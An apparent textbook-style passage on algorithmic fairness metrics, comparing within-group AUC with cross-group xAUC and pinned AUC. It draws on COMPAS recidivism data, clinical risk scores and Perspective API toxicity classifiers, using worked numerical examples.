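Suppose a tool scores eight people. In group A the negatives score 1 and 2 and the positives score 3 and 4. Group B is the same, except that the tool adds 2 to everyone's score.

| | Negatives | Positives | AUC | False positive rate at a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1 | 0% |
| Group B | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 | 100% |

Within each group, every positive outscores every negative, so both AUCs are 1. But an agency that detains everyone with a score of 3 or more would detain only the positives in group A and everyone in group B. The base rate is 50% in both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference.

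This works for any scores and any constant, because adding the same number to every score in a group doesn't change their order, so the group's AUC stays the same. Halving everyone's scores, as in the previous section, makes the tool wrong about everybody. Halving or raising only one group's scores makes the tool favor one group over the other, without changing either group's AUC.

*One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) shows that AUC equals one half plus a weighted average, over all thresholds, of the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The weights depend on where people's scores lie, so when an analyst computes AUC separately for each group, the weights come from that group's own scores. For group A in the example, the thresholds that contribute are 2, 3 and 4, where the differences are 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Each has a weight of one quarter, so the weighted differences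 add up to 0.5 and the AUC is 1. For group B, the contributing thresholds are 4, 5 and 6. The threshold in use, 3, adds nothing to group B's AUC because it classifies everyone in the group as high risk, which makes both rates 100%. The two AUCs are equal, but they summarize performance at different sets of thresholds, while the agency applies the same threshold to both groups.

Broward County's data contain a similar shift between women and men, though not between Black and white defendants. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. The same label therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version of the test for women, but the county did not use it. Comparing AUC among women with AUC among men could not have revealed the problem, however large it was.

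For race, the comparison comes out differently. Flores and colleagues give the share of people with a new arrest at each risk level:

| Risk level | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

If COMPAS had added points to Black defendants' scores, as the invented tool adds 2 to group B's, Black defendants would have had fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same score. They had slightly more, which is good evidence against that kind of bias, at least if arrests are a fair record of who offends. But this evidence comes from a calibration check, which compares outcomes at the same score, and not from AUC.

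COMPAS therefore resembles the 200-person example more than the eight-person one. The 200-person score would pass both of Northpointe's tests, because its AUC is 0.747 in each group and its positive predictive value at a threshold of 0.8 is 80% in each. It is also calibrated within each group. But it would fail ProPublica's test, with a false positive rate of 8% in group A (5 of 65) and 43% in group B (15 of 35).

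ProPublica's own counts also give nearly equal AUCs alongside unequal error rates. For a score with only two values, AUC is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate. If we reduce COMPAS to ProPublica's two categories, the AUC is the average of 72% and 55% for Black defendants and of 52% and 77% for white defendants, or about 0.64 for both. Black defendants have a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate, and these differences almost cancel out in the AUC. Black defendants who did not reoffend were still wrongly flagged about twice as often as white defendants who did not.

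Northpointe regarded such differences in error rates as a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups with different score distributions. ProPublica accepted that Black defendants as a group were more likely to have a new arrest, but called this "not the whole story". It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the point of view of the person passing sentence but biased from the defendant's. When base rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both points of view, so the disagreement is partly about which matters more.

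AUC does not settle that disagreement, and accepting the third premise means assuming an answer to it. A tool that ranks people equally well within each of two groups can overstate one group's risk, as in the eight-person example. It can also produce very different error rates for the two groups without overstating anyone's risk, as in the 200-person example. Kallus and Zhou add that within-group AUC leaves out every comparison between a person in one group and a person in the other. They found a large racial gap in such comparisons with a score they trained on COMPAS data.

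### The case for reporting it anyway

Equal AUCs do show that the score puts a positive above a negative about equally often within each group. This matters because a low AUC is harder to fix than a shift. An agency that noticed the shift in the eight-person example could subtract 2 from every score in group B, or use a threshold of 5 for that group, and make no errors. If group B's AUC were 0.5 instead, no such adjustment would help, because the tool would have no useful information about the order of risk within the group. The agency would need better data or a different tool.

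Within-group AUC also has practical advantages over the measures that ProPublica used. Flores and colleagues chose it partly because the base rate does not affect it. It also requires no threshold, whereas the size of ProPublica's gap depends on whether high risk starts at a score of 5 or 8. Some errors in the data also have little effect on it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the two-year data sets, which kept too many people with a new arrest. This mistake inflates the base rates and the positive predictive values, but it should have little effect on AUC or the false positive rate, as long as the extra people had scores similar to those of the other positives.

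The defenders' best argument, however, uses AUC as only one part of a test. Following professional standards for educational and psychological tests, Flores and colleagues separate the *degree* of prediction from its *form*. They used AUC to measure degree, which is how strongly the score relates to the outcome. They used logistic regression to check form, which is whether a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in each group. Each additional point on the COMPAS scale multiplied the odds of a new arrest by about 1.30, and this figure was almost the same for both races. Once the model included the score, age and sex, being Black multiplied the odds by 1.09, which was not statistically significantly different from 1.

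A test of form would detect the tool that adds 2 to group B's scores, because everyone with a score of 3 is positive in group A and negative in group B. A test of degree would detect a tool that ranks one group almost at random, which a test of form can miss. For example, a tool that gave everyone their group's base rate as a score would pass the test of form, even though its AUC would be 0.5 in each group. The two tests together therefore make a much stronger case for COMPAS than equal AUC alone, but they don't remove the gap in error rates that ProPublica found.

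Other AUC-based measures also include the within-group comparison. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (2022) warns that methods that compare only pairs from different groups can miss differences in within-group AUC, and *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) requires both within-group and between-group AUC to be close to the overall AUC. In medicine, *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, reports the difference in within-group AUC alongside differences in error rates and each group's calibration error, but does not claim that a model can satisfy all of these criteria.

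## Ranking people across groups: the cross-group AUC

If groups A and B share a queue for housing, someone from group A who is heading for a crisis also competes with people from group B. Within-group AUC leaves out these comparisons, so Kallus and Zhou introduced the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to measure how well a score ranks people from different groups against each other.

### One measure in two directions

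xAUC(A, B) is the probability that a random positive from group A outscores a random negative from group B, with ties counting half. Reversing the groups gives xAUC(B, A), the probability that a random positive from group B outscores a random negative from group A. The difference between the two is the *xAUC disparity*.

An xAUC is estimated by counting pairs, as for the ordinary AUC, but the positives come from one group and the negatives from the other. In the 200-person example, group A has 35 positives, 20 of them with a score of 0.8, and group B has 35 negatives, 15 of them with a score of 0.8. This gives 35 × 35 = 1,225 pairs. The positive has the higher score in 20 × 20 = 400 pairs and ties in 20 × 15 + 15 × 20 = 600. Each tie counts as half, so xAUC(A, B) is (400 + 300) / 1,225 = 0.571.

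| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Positive higher | Ties | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2,275 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.747 |
| B | B | 2,275 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.747 |
| A | B | 1,225 | 400 | 600 | 0.571 |
| B | A | 4,225 | 3,600 | 600 | 0.923 |
| Either | Either | 10,000 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 0.80 |

The within-group AUCs are identical, but the cross-group AUCs differ by 0.35. The score ranks group A's positives above group B's negatives 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance, but ranks group B's positives above group A's negatives 92% of the time.

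The low cross-group AUC harms different people depending on how the score is used. If the score orders a queue for housing, group A's positives are harmed, because people from group B who would have managed without help often go ahead of them. If a judge uses the score to decide whom to detain, group B's negatives are harmed, because they look almost as dangerous as people from group A who are later rearrested.

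Kallus and Zhou's formula counts only the pairs in which the positive has the strictly higher score. This makes no difference for a score with many decimal places, but here it would give 0.327 and 0.852, so anyone with a coarse score should count ties as half. Ordinary AUC software can compute the cross-group AUC if it receives only the positives of one group and the negatives of the other. The standard method for confidence intervals, by DeLong and colleagues, also applies.

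The xAUC is also the area under the xROC curve, which plots one group's true positive rate against the other's false positive rate at every threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the curve for A over B has a false positive rate of 43% (15 of group B's 35 negatives) and a true positive rate of 57% (20 of group A's 35 positives). The curve for B over A has a false positive rate of 8% and a true positive rate of 92%.

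Each point of an xROC curve uses the same threshold for both groups, as an agency with a single cut-off does. The xAUC can therefore reveal a shift that within-group AUC misses. In the previous section's eight-person example, where the tool added 2 to everyone's score in group B, both within-group AUCs were 1. xAUC(B, A) is also 1, but xAUC(A, B) is only 0.5, because group A's positives and group B's negatives have the same scores, 3 and 4.

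Kallus and Zhou also define *balanced* variants, which compare one group's positives with all negatives, or one group's negatives with all positives. In the 200-person example, a random positive from group A outscores a random negative from the two groups combined with probability 0.686, and a random positive from group B does so with probability 0.862. A random positive from the two groups combined outscores a random negative from group A with probability 0.862, and one from group B with probability 0.686. Comparing the variants shows whether a disparity affects mainly positives or mainly negatives. Here it affects both equally, because the example is symmetrical. Researchers who test filters for toxic comments use similar comparisons.

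### What the pooled AUC is made of

The AUC for all 200 people is a weighted average of the four AUCs in the table. To see why, draw a random positive and a random negative. The positive comes from group *g* with probability P(*g* | positive), and the negative comes from group *h* with probability P(*h* | negative). Once we know the two groups, the chance that the positive ranks higher is xAUC(*g*, *h*), which is simply the within-group AUC if *g* and *h* are the same. Adding up over all combinations gives

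AUC = Σ*g* Σ*h* P(*g* | positive) × P(*h* | negative) × xAUC(*g*, *h*).

Group A has 35% of the positives and 65% of the negatives, and group B has the rest. The terms are therefore 0.35 × 0.65 × 0.747 = 0.17 for pairs within group A, another 0.17 for pairs within group B, 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.571 = 0.07 for pairs with a positive from A and a negative from B, and 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.923 = 0.39 for pairs with a positive from B and a negative from A. They add up to 0.80.

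This explains how the pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC in either group. About 42% of all pairs match a positive from group B with a negative from group A, and these pairs are easy to rank correctly because group B has the higher base rate and most of the high scores. The earlier tool that gives everyone their group's base rate as a score, here 0.35 or 0.65, has an AUC of 0.5 within each group. It ranks all of these easy pairs correctly and every pair of a group A positive and a group B negative incorrectly. With half credit for the within-group pairs, which are all tied, its pooled AUC is 0.2275 + 0.4225 = 0.65. If a developer reports only the pooled AUC, that figure may partly reflect how much the groups differ.

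The pooled AUC can also be lower than both within-group AUCs. In the eight-person example, the within-group AUCs are both 1 and the cross-group AUCs are 0.5 and 1, so the pooled AUC is the average of all four, 0.875.

The pooled AUC weights each kind of pair by how common it is, so it can be good even when the tool ranks the rarer kind of cross-group pair very badly. In the 200-person example, only 12% of the pairs match a positive from group A with a negative from group B. If the tool ranked all of these pairs in the wrong order and did as well as before on the rest, the pooled AUC would still be 0.73.

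### The reanalysis of the COMPAS data

Kallus and Zhou tested the measure on ProPublica's data from Broward County. Northpointe's scores from 1 to 10 were too coarse for their purpose, so they trained their own score, a logistic regression on 402 variables such as age and prior arrests, using data on 6,167 people. They trained it on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Their results are therefore about a score built from the COMPAS data, and only indirectly about the COMPAS tool.

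In the xAUC paper, a positive is someone who did *not* reoffend and a high score means that the person looks safe, so readers have to reverse the coding. Reversing both the outcome and the score leaves every pair's result unchanged but swaps the groups' roles. The paper's xAUC of Black over white defendants is the probability that a Black defendant who did not reoffend ranks as safer than a white defendant who did. With reoffending as the positive outcome, the same number is the xAUC of white over Black defendants. The paper also labels the outcome inconsistently, as recidivism in some places and violent recidivism in others.

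The within-group AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so by this measure the score ranked Black defendants more accurately, if anything. The cross-group figures differed far more. When a white defendant who reoffended was paired with a Black defendant who did not, the white defendant had the higher risk score in 60.4% of pairs. When the defendant who reoffended was Black and the other was white, the one who reoffended had the higher score in 81.3% of pairs.

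An AUC of 0.604 is too high to support Kallus and Zhou's description of Black "innocents" as "nearly indistinguishable" from "guilty" whites. Nobody in the data is innocent or guilty in the legal sense either, since the tool predicts an outcome that has not happened yet. But the gap of 0.21 is about seven times its standard error, so chance does not explain it. Nor does the type of model, since a ranking algorithm called RankBoost gave AUCs of 0.599 and 0.827.

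The balanced variants show where the gap comes from. Among people who reoffended, Black defendants outscored a random non-reoffender 77% of the time and white defendants 64% of the time. Among people who did not reoffend, white defendants scored below a random reoffender 78% of the time and Black defendants 70% of the time. Because the difference is larger among reoffenders, Kallus and Zhou infer that the score mainly errs by underestimating the risk of white people who go on to reoffend. They also found 15 white reoffenders who scored lower than nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend.

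They ran the same analysis on three other data sets. The Framingham study followed people for ten years to see who developed coronary heart disease (4,658 people). The German credit data record who repaid a loan (1,000 people). The Adult data, from a US census, record who earned more than $50,000 a year (30,162 people). The table lists first the group whose positives did worse across groups, with standard errors in brackets.

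| Data and positive outcome | Group 1 / group 2 | AUC within 1 / within 2 | xAUC(1, 2) | xAUC(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | White / Black | 0.701 / 0.737 | 0.604 (0.023) | 0.813 (0.018) |
| Framingham, heart disease | Women / men | 0.768 / 0.768 | 0.737 (0.020) | 0.795 (0.013) |
| German credit, repayment | Under 25 / 25 and over | 0.726 / 0.788 | 0.708 (0.048) | 0.802 (0.031) |
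| Adult, high income | Black / white | 0.923 / 0.898 | 0.865 (0.010) | 0.944 (0.004) |

The Framingham score ranks people equally well among men and among women, but it is more likely to rank a man who will develop heart disease above a woman who will not than to rank a woman who will develop it above a man who will not. If doctors gave preventive care to the highest scorers first, some men who did not need it would get it ahead of women who did. In both the Adult and COMPAS data, the within-group AUC is higher for Black people, but the cross-group comparison favours white people. For the Adult data, this assumes that high scores bring benefits such as cheaper loans.

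The German credit result is much weaker than the others because the sample is too small. The two xAUCs come from different people, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.057, and a gap of 0.094 could easily be chance.

### Scores that follow bell curves

If the scores of positives and negatives in each group follow normal distributions, the xAUC has a simple formula. Write μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, with 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. Then

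xAUC(A, B) = Φ( (μ*A*1 − μ*B*0) / √(σ*A*1² + σ*B*0²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The xAUC rises with the distance between group A's positives and group B's negatives, and as long as the positives have the higher mean, it falls as either spread grows.

Suppose all four standard deviations are 1, negatives average 0 and positives 1 in group A, and everyone in group B scores half a point more. The AUC within each group is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. But group A's positives are on average only half a point above group B's negatives, which gives an xAUC of 0.64. Group B's positives are on average 1.5 points above group A's negatives, which gives 0.86. With equal spreads, the disparity always favours the positives of the group with the larger sum of mean scores for positives and negatives.

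Comparing average scores among positives and among negatives can miss an xAUC disparity, because the disparity can arise from differences in spread alone. For example, suppose negatives average 0 and positives average 1 in both groups. In group A, the standard deviation is 1 for positives and 2 for negatives, and in group B it is the reverse. Both within-group AUCs are then 0.67, but xAUC(A, B) is 0.76 because it compares the two narrow distributions, while xAUC(B, A) is 0.64 because it compares the two wide ones.

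### What a disparity means when base rates differ

The disparity of 0.35 in the 200-person example arises because group B has more people at high risk, and an imperfect score gives high values to many of them who turn out to be negatives. The score is calibrated within each group, so the disparity does not come from overstating or understating anyone's risk. An anonymous reviewer of Kallus and Zhou's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, raised this problem, writing that even the best possible predictor can have a large disparity, while a score that consistently misjudges one group's risk can have none.

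A small change to the 200-person example nearly proves the reviewer's point. Adding 0.01 to every score in group A gives its members scores of 0.81 or 0.21, while group B's members still have 0.80 or 0.20. Members of group A now rank above the members of group B they were tied with. xAUC(A, B) rises from 0.571 to 0.816, and xAUC(B, A) falls from 0.923 to 0.852. The disparity therefore shrinks from 0.35 to 0.04, while the pooled AUC stays at 0.80.

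The score is now slightly less well calibrated, and the agency has learned nothing new about anyone. The change has only put people from group A ahead of people from group B who have the same chance of a new arrest. If the agency selected the 25 highest scorers, all of them would now come from group A. Such a tiny change would have less effect on real scores, because they have more than two values, but it would work the same way.

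Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling a disparity unfair when base rates differ "implicitly assumes equipoise". They mean that we want random non-reoffenders from each group to face similar risks of misranking, as if we drew people equally from each group instead of in the proportions in which they occur. This assumption greatly affects how large the disparity looks. With ties counting half, the score misranks 43% of pairs with a positive from group A and a negative from group B, and 8% of pairs with a positive from B and a negative from A, a ratio of more than five to one. But the second kind of pair is more than three times as common, so the score makes the equivalent of 525 errors on the first kind and 325 on the second.

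Both ways of counting are valid. An agency that wants to know how often its queue puts people in the wrong order needs the numbers of pairs. A person from group B who will not be arrested again has more reason to look at the rate, because the rarity of such pairs in the population does not help that person.

The reviewer preferred a test of differential prediction, like the one Flores and colleagues ran on COMPAS. That test found no bias, and the reviewer asked which result we should believe. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Kallus and Zhou's own COMPAS score was well calibrated for both races and still had a disparity of 0.21. A disparity alone is therefore poor evidence that a score is faulty, and someone who finds one should check calibration before blaming the tool. But it still describes what happens when two groups compete for the same places. Another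 reviewer defended the paper on similar lines, arguing that no metric can determine when an agency should give up accuracy for a smaller disparity, because that depends on the context.

### What it costs to remove the disparity

Kallus and Zhou present the xAUC as a way to diagnose problems and doubt that agencies should adjust scores to equalise it. They nevertheless worked out what an adjustment would involve. They replaced each score *x* in the disadvantaged group with

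*h*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α*x* + β))),

fixed β at −2, and searched for the α between 0 and 5 that made the two xAUCs most nearly equal. The function is strictly increasing, so both within-group AUCs stay the same.

On the COMPAS data the best α was 4.70. One xAUC rose from 0.604 to 0.724, the other fell from 0.813 to 0.716, and the pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. The pooled AUC also fell on the German credit data, from 0.798 to 0.779, but it hardly changed on the Adult data (0.905 to 0.902) or the Framingham data (0.771 to 0.772).

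The loss of AUC is small because the gain in one direction offsets most of the loss in the other. The effect on individual scores is larger. With these values of α and β, the adjustment would lower a Black defendant's predicted risk from 50% to 41%, or from 80% to 74%, while white defendants' scores would stay the same. A judge who detained everyone with an adjusted risk above 50% would in effect use a threshold of 50% for white defendants and about 57% for Black defendants. Kallus and Zhou note that laws against disparate treatment tend to require the same threshold for every group. Since their original score was calibrated, the adjusted one would also understate most Black defendants' chances of reoffending.

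They also considered changing one group's scores so that the true positive rates are equal at every threshold. The positives in both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so comparing group A's positives with group B's negatives gives the AUC within group B. In the same way, xAUC(B, A) becomes the AUC within group A. The remaining disparity is the difference between the within-group AUCs, which would be about 0.04 for the COMPAS score. The adjustment cannot remove this difference because it comes from ranking one group less accurately.

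Two xROC curves can have the same area under them and still differ in shape. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment*, applied Kallus and Zhou's logistic adjustment to a model with xAUCs of 0.790 and 0.578 on the COMPAS data. The gap between the xAUCs fell to 0.03, but the two xROC curves remained far apart, so the groups could still fare very differently at a particular cut-off.

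Their alternative, xOrder, works on the ranking and ignores the scores. It starts with one ranked list for each group and merges them without changing the order within either group. Among all possible merged lists, it looks for the one with the highest value of AUC − λ × disparity, where the user chooses λ, the weight given to disparity. On the COMPAS and Adult data, this brought both the xROC curves and the areas under them closer together.

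Cui and colleagues also prove that there is always a merged list with a disparity close to zero. For two groups with 35 positives and 65 negatives, or the reverse, the disparity can be reduced to 1/35 (about 0.03) or less. This is true no matter how badly the tool ranks people within each group. An agency can therefore nearly always remove the disparity without learning anything more about the people it scores, so a disparity close to zero is weak evidence of the score's quality.

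With three or more groups, it may not be clear which group to adjust, because there may be no group that is ahead of all the others. Cui and colleagues point out that a random member of group 1 may usually outscore a random member of group 2, while group 2 has the same advantage over group 3, and group 3 has it over group 1.

*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) changes fewer scores. It uses optimal transport to pair each score in the disadvantaged group with one in the other group, choosing the pairs that move the scores least overall. It then moves the scores of only a chosen share of the disadvantaged group, starting with the highest scorers, who are most likely to be positives. A share of zero leaves the original scores in place, and a share of one brings the two groups' distributions close together.

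They tested it on several data sets, including the COMPAS data divided by sex and the clinical records of 43,945 patients, which were used to predict autism diagnoses. In most comparisons it kept a higher AUC than xOrder or the logistic adjustment at the same disparity. On the autism records it took 6 minutes, compared with 35 for xOrder and about a second for the logistic adjustment.

In a version for agencies that care only about the highest scorers, Liu and colleagues report that the ranking and the disparity improved together on most of the data sets. Part of that gain came from retraining the model to rank the highest scorers better, because they compared the adjusted scores with those of the model before retraining. On the autism records, retraining raised the AUC among the highest scorers from 0.63 to 0.75.

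The autism data also show why the reason for a difference in base rates matters. In the records, 3.1% of male patients and 1.0% of female patients have a diagnosis, and Liu and colleagues treat female patients as the disadvantaged group. If doctors overlook autism in girls and women, raising their scores could correct an error in the records. If the difference is real, raising their scores ranks some female patients above male patients who are more likely to have autism. The xAUC can't distinguish these cases because it is calculated as if the recorded diagnoses were correct.

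### Training a fairer score from the start

A developer can also penalise differences between groups while training the model. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) did this for 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and patient characteristic. They penalised differences in the distribution of scores, either among all patients or among patients with the same outcome. To handle more than two groups, they compared each group's positives with the negatives of all other groups combined, and each group's negatives with the others' positives.

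Cross-group ranking generally got worse as the penalty grew, whichever penalty Pfohl and colleagues used. In some cases the groups' figures moved closer together and at least one group gained, but at the expense of others. The researchers did not penalise the xAUC disparity itself, so a method that did might reduce ranking accuracy less. Their results show that making groups' scores more alike can make the ranking less accurate for every group.

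Other researchers include the AUCs in the training goal. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* warns that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint on these AUCs by ranking everyone at random, which makes every within-group and cross-group AUC 0.5. Training must therefore also raise the pooled AUC.

The paper mainly addresses the problem that developers often have wrong group labels, because people decline to answer truthfully or because software has guessed their sex from a photograph. If a model meets the constraint for the recorded groups, the paper proves a limit on how much it can violate the constraint for the true groups. That limit depends on the chance that a pair contains at least one wrong label. If 10% of labels are wrong, that chance is about 19%, so the guarantee still allows a violation of up to 0.19, nearly as large as the COMPAS disparity. The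 proposed method is stricter and requires the constraint to hold for every set of pairs that might plausibly be the true one.

The researchers flipped some of the group labels in the training data and measured the largest gap between the pooled AUC and any within-group or cross-group AUC. On the Adult data, grouped by sex and with half the labels flipped, the gap was 0.032 with the new method, 0.038 with an earlier fairness method and 0.077 with no fairness constraint. The pooled AUCs were 0.898, 0.901 and 0.913. But with two groups and half the labels flipped, the labels carry no information about the true groups. The earlier method still halved the gap, and did almost as well as with 10% of labels flipped. Something other than the group labels must explain much of the improvement, so this experiment is weak evidence that the new method protects people whose group the developer recorded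 wrongly.

### Scores that predict when something will happen

Many medical scores predict how soon an event will occur, and some patients leave a study before it does. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) extends the xAUC to such scores by splitting up concordance, the measure ProPublica used for COMPAS. The xCI is the probability that someone from one group who has the event earlier has a higher score than someone from another group who has it later. As with AUC, the pooled concordance is a weighted average of the values for each combination of groups.

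They trained three models to predict strokes within ten years, using data from three long-running American heart studies. The Cox model, the most common type of the three, had a concordance of 0.718 among Black participants and 0.754 among white participants. When a Black participant had a stroke before a white one, the model ranked the pair correctly 83% of the time, but when the white participant had the stroke first, it ranked the pair correctly only 62% of the time. Differences in stroke rates could produce this gap, just as differences in base rates can produce gaps in the xAUC.

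Wang and colleagues also checked PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, on the records of about 20,000 patients. Concordance was higher among women (0.825) than among men (0.745), so a comparison within each sex would suggest that the equations work better for women. In pairs of one man and one woman, the equations ranked the man higher 81.5% of the time when he had the earlier event, and the woman higher 75.5% of the time when she did. Wang and colleagues consider this gap small, and think such gaps matter most when patients compete for limited places and less when everyone eligible can have a cheap preventive service.

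Leaving a person's group out of the model can reduce the gap, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues predicted deaths among 7,874 residents of a Minnesota county aged 50 or over. With sex in a Cox model, the xCI was 0.805 when the man died first and 0.426 when the woman did, which is worse than chance. Without sex, the figures were 0.641 and 0.628, and concordance within each sex hardly changed. The researchers then altered every woman's data, adding one unit to one blood measurement and subtracting one unit from another, so that sex could be predicted from the blood tests. The model still had no variable for sex, but the gap widened again, to 0.775 and 0.465.

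## Comparing a subgroup with everyone else: toxicity scores

Many websites use software to estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes one widely used service, Perspective API. Here each score is for a comment instead of a person, and a positive is a comment that human raters called toxic. A comment belongs to a group if it mentions that group, regardless of who wrote it.

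The xAUC compares two groups with each other. Comments mention dozens of identities, so Jigsaw's researchers compared each identity with the rest of the data.

### The trouble with identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes early classifiers that gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, which came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about a tenth of the comments were toxic, more than half of those containing "gay" must have been toxic, so the classifiers learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data conference, include another example, "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82.

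Who is harmed by such a fault depends on how the website uses the score. If it deletes high-scoring comments, the fault harms people who want to discuss gay life. But Dixon and colleagues note that if moderators review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no threshold, and they saw that AUC computed within each group would miss the problem. Their example is an invented model that scores comments containing the word "short" much higher than comments containing "tall" or "average", whether or not the comments are toxic. The AUC is 0.93 within the comments for each word. It falls to 0.79 for all comments together, but readers cannot tell from it which word is affected.

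Their solution was the *pinned AUC*. For each identity term, they mix equal numbers of comments from the subgroup and the full data and compute the AUC of the mixture. In the invented example, this AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

They then used pinned AUC to test a fix. They added 4,620 Wikipedia passages containing the affected terms, nearly all harmless, to the 127,820 training comments. The test set had 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am" and "I hate all". The differences between each term's pinned AUC and the overall AUC shrank by 36% in total, while the AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. Adding the same number of random passages made the differences slightly larger, so the choice of passages mattered, not just the amount of data.

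### How the base rate distorts it

Some of the same researchers soon warned against the measure. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that pinned AUC changes with the subgroup's base rate even if the classifier scores every comment as before.

In an invented example, a classifier gives non-toxic comments a score of 0.2 and toxic comments 0.5, but adds 0.3 whenever a comment mentions a certain identity. A harmless comment about that identity therefore scores 0.5, the same as a toxic comment about anything else. We compute the pinned AUC on 100 comments that mention the identity and 100 from the full data, 50 of them toxic. We assume the identity is so rare that none of the second hundred mention it. Every toxic comment then scores higher than every non-toxic one, except that toxic comments from the full data tie with harmless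 comments about the identity.

| Toxic comments among the 100 about the identity | All pairs | Tied pairs | Pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,100 | 4,000 | 0.780 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.875 |
| 80 | 9,100 | 1,000 | 0.945 |

The classifier has the same fault in every row, but the pinned AUC rises with the share of toxic comments. Like the pooled AUC in the previous section, it is a weighted average of four AUCs, and the pairs in which the fault appears become rarer as that share grows. The fault can therefore look smallest for the identities that attract the most abuse.

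Borkan and colleagues produced the same effect with the first version of Perspective's classifier. They randomly removed half of the non-toxic sentences containing "gay" from the artificial test set, so 66% of the remaining sentences with that word were toxic. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the classifier had not changed.

Pinned AUC can also completely miss a difference between groups. In the 200-person example, it is 0.788 for both groups, although the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 is 8% for group A and 43% for group B. Group A's positives tend to rank too low and group B's negatives too high, and both kinds of error count equally in the AUC of the mixture.

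### Five separate measures

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single metric with five. The paper uses *background* to mean the comments that do not mention the identity.

- *Subgroup AUC* is the within-group AUC for comments that mention the identity.
- *BPSN AUC* (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with non-toxic comments about the identity. A low value means that harmless comments about the identity score too high, which leads to false positives.
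- *BNSP AUC* (background negative, subgroup positive) compares non-toxic background comments with toxic comments about the identity. A low value means that abuse involving the identity scores too low, which leads to false negatives.
- The *positive average equality gap* compares toxic comments with toxic comments. It is the probability that one about the identity outscores one from the background, minus one half, with ties counting half.
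- The *negative average equality gap* does the same for non-toxic comments.

The gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero is ideal. A value above zero means that comments about the identity tend to score higher. The positive gap also equals an average difference in true positive rates across thresholds, which is where its name comes from. The paper's formula for this average difference has the opposite sign, but the published results follow the convention given here.

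For the invented classifier above, the subgroup AUC is 1, the BPSN AUC is 0.5 and the BNSP AUC is 1. A difference of 0.3 points in score produces the maximum value of 0.5 for both gaps. These figures are the same in all three rows of the table because none of the measures combines different kinds of comparison in proportions that depend on the base rate.

With only two groups, the BPSN and BNSP AUCs are the two directions of the xAUC. In the 200-person example, both gaps are −0.18 for group A and +0.18 for group B.

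Borkan and colleagues simulated several faults to see which measures would detect them:

| Simulated fault in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Toxic and non-toxic overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
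| More spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Only the gaps clearly detect the small shift. Whether that shift matters depends on how the scores are used, since one threshold could still separate nearly all toxic comments from non-toxic ones. None of the five measures detects the wider spread in the last row. The researchers consider differences in the AUCs a likely sign of harmful bias, and a gap alone a weaker sign.

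### Results for Perspective

They applied the measures to the first version of Perspective's classifier and to a later one, TOXICITY@6, whose developers had added harmless examples as Dixon and colleagues had proposed. On the artificial sentences, the three worst terms were these:

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, later version |
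|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

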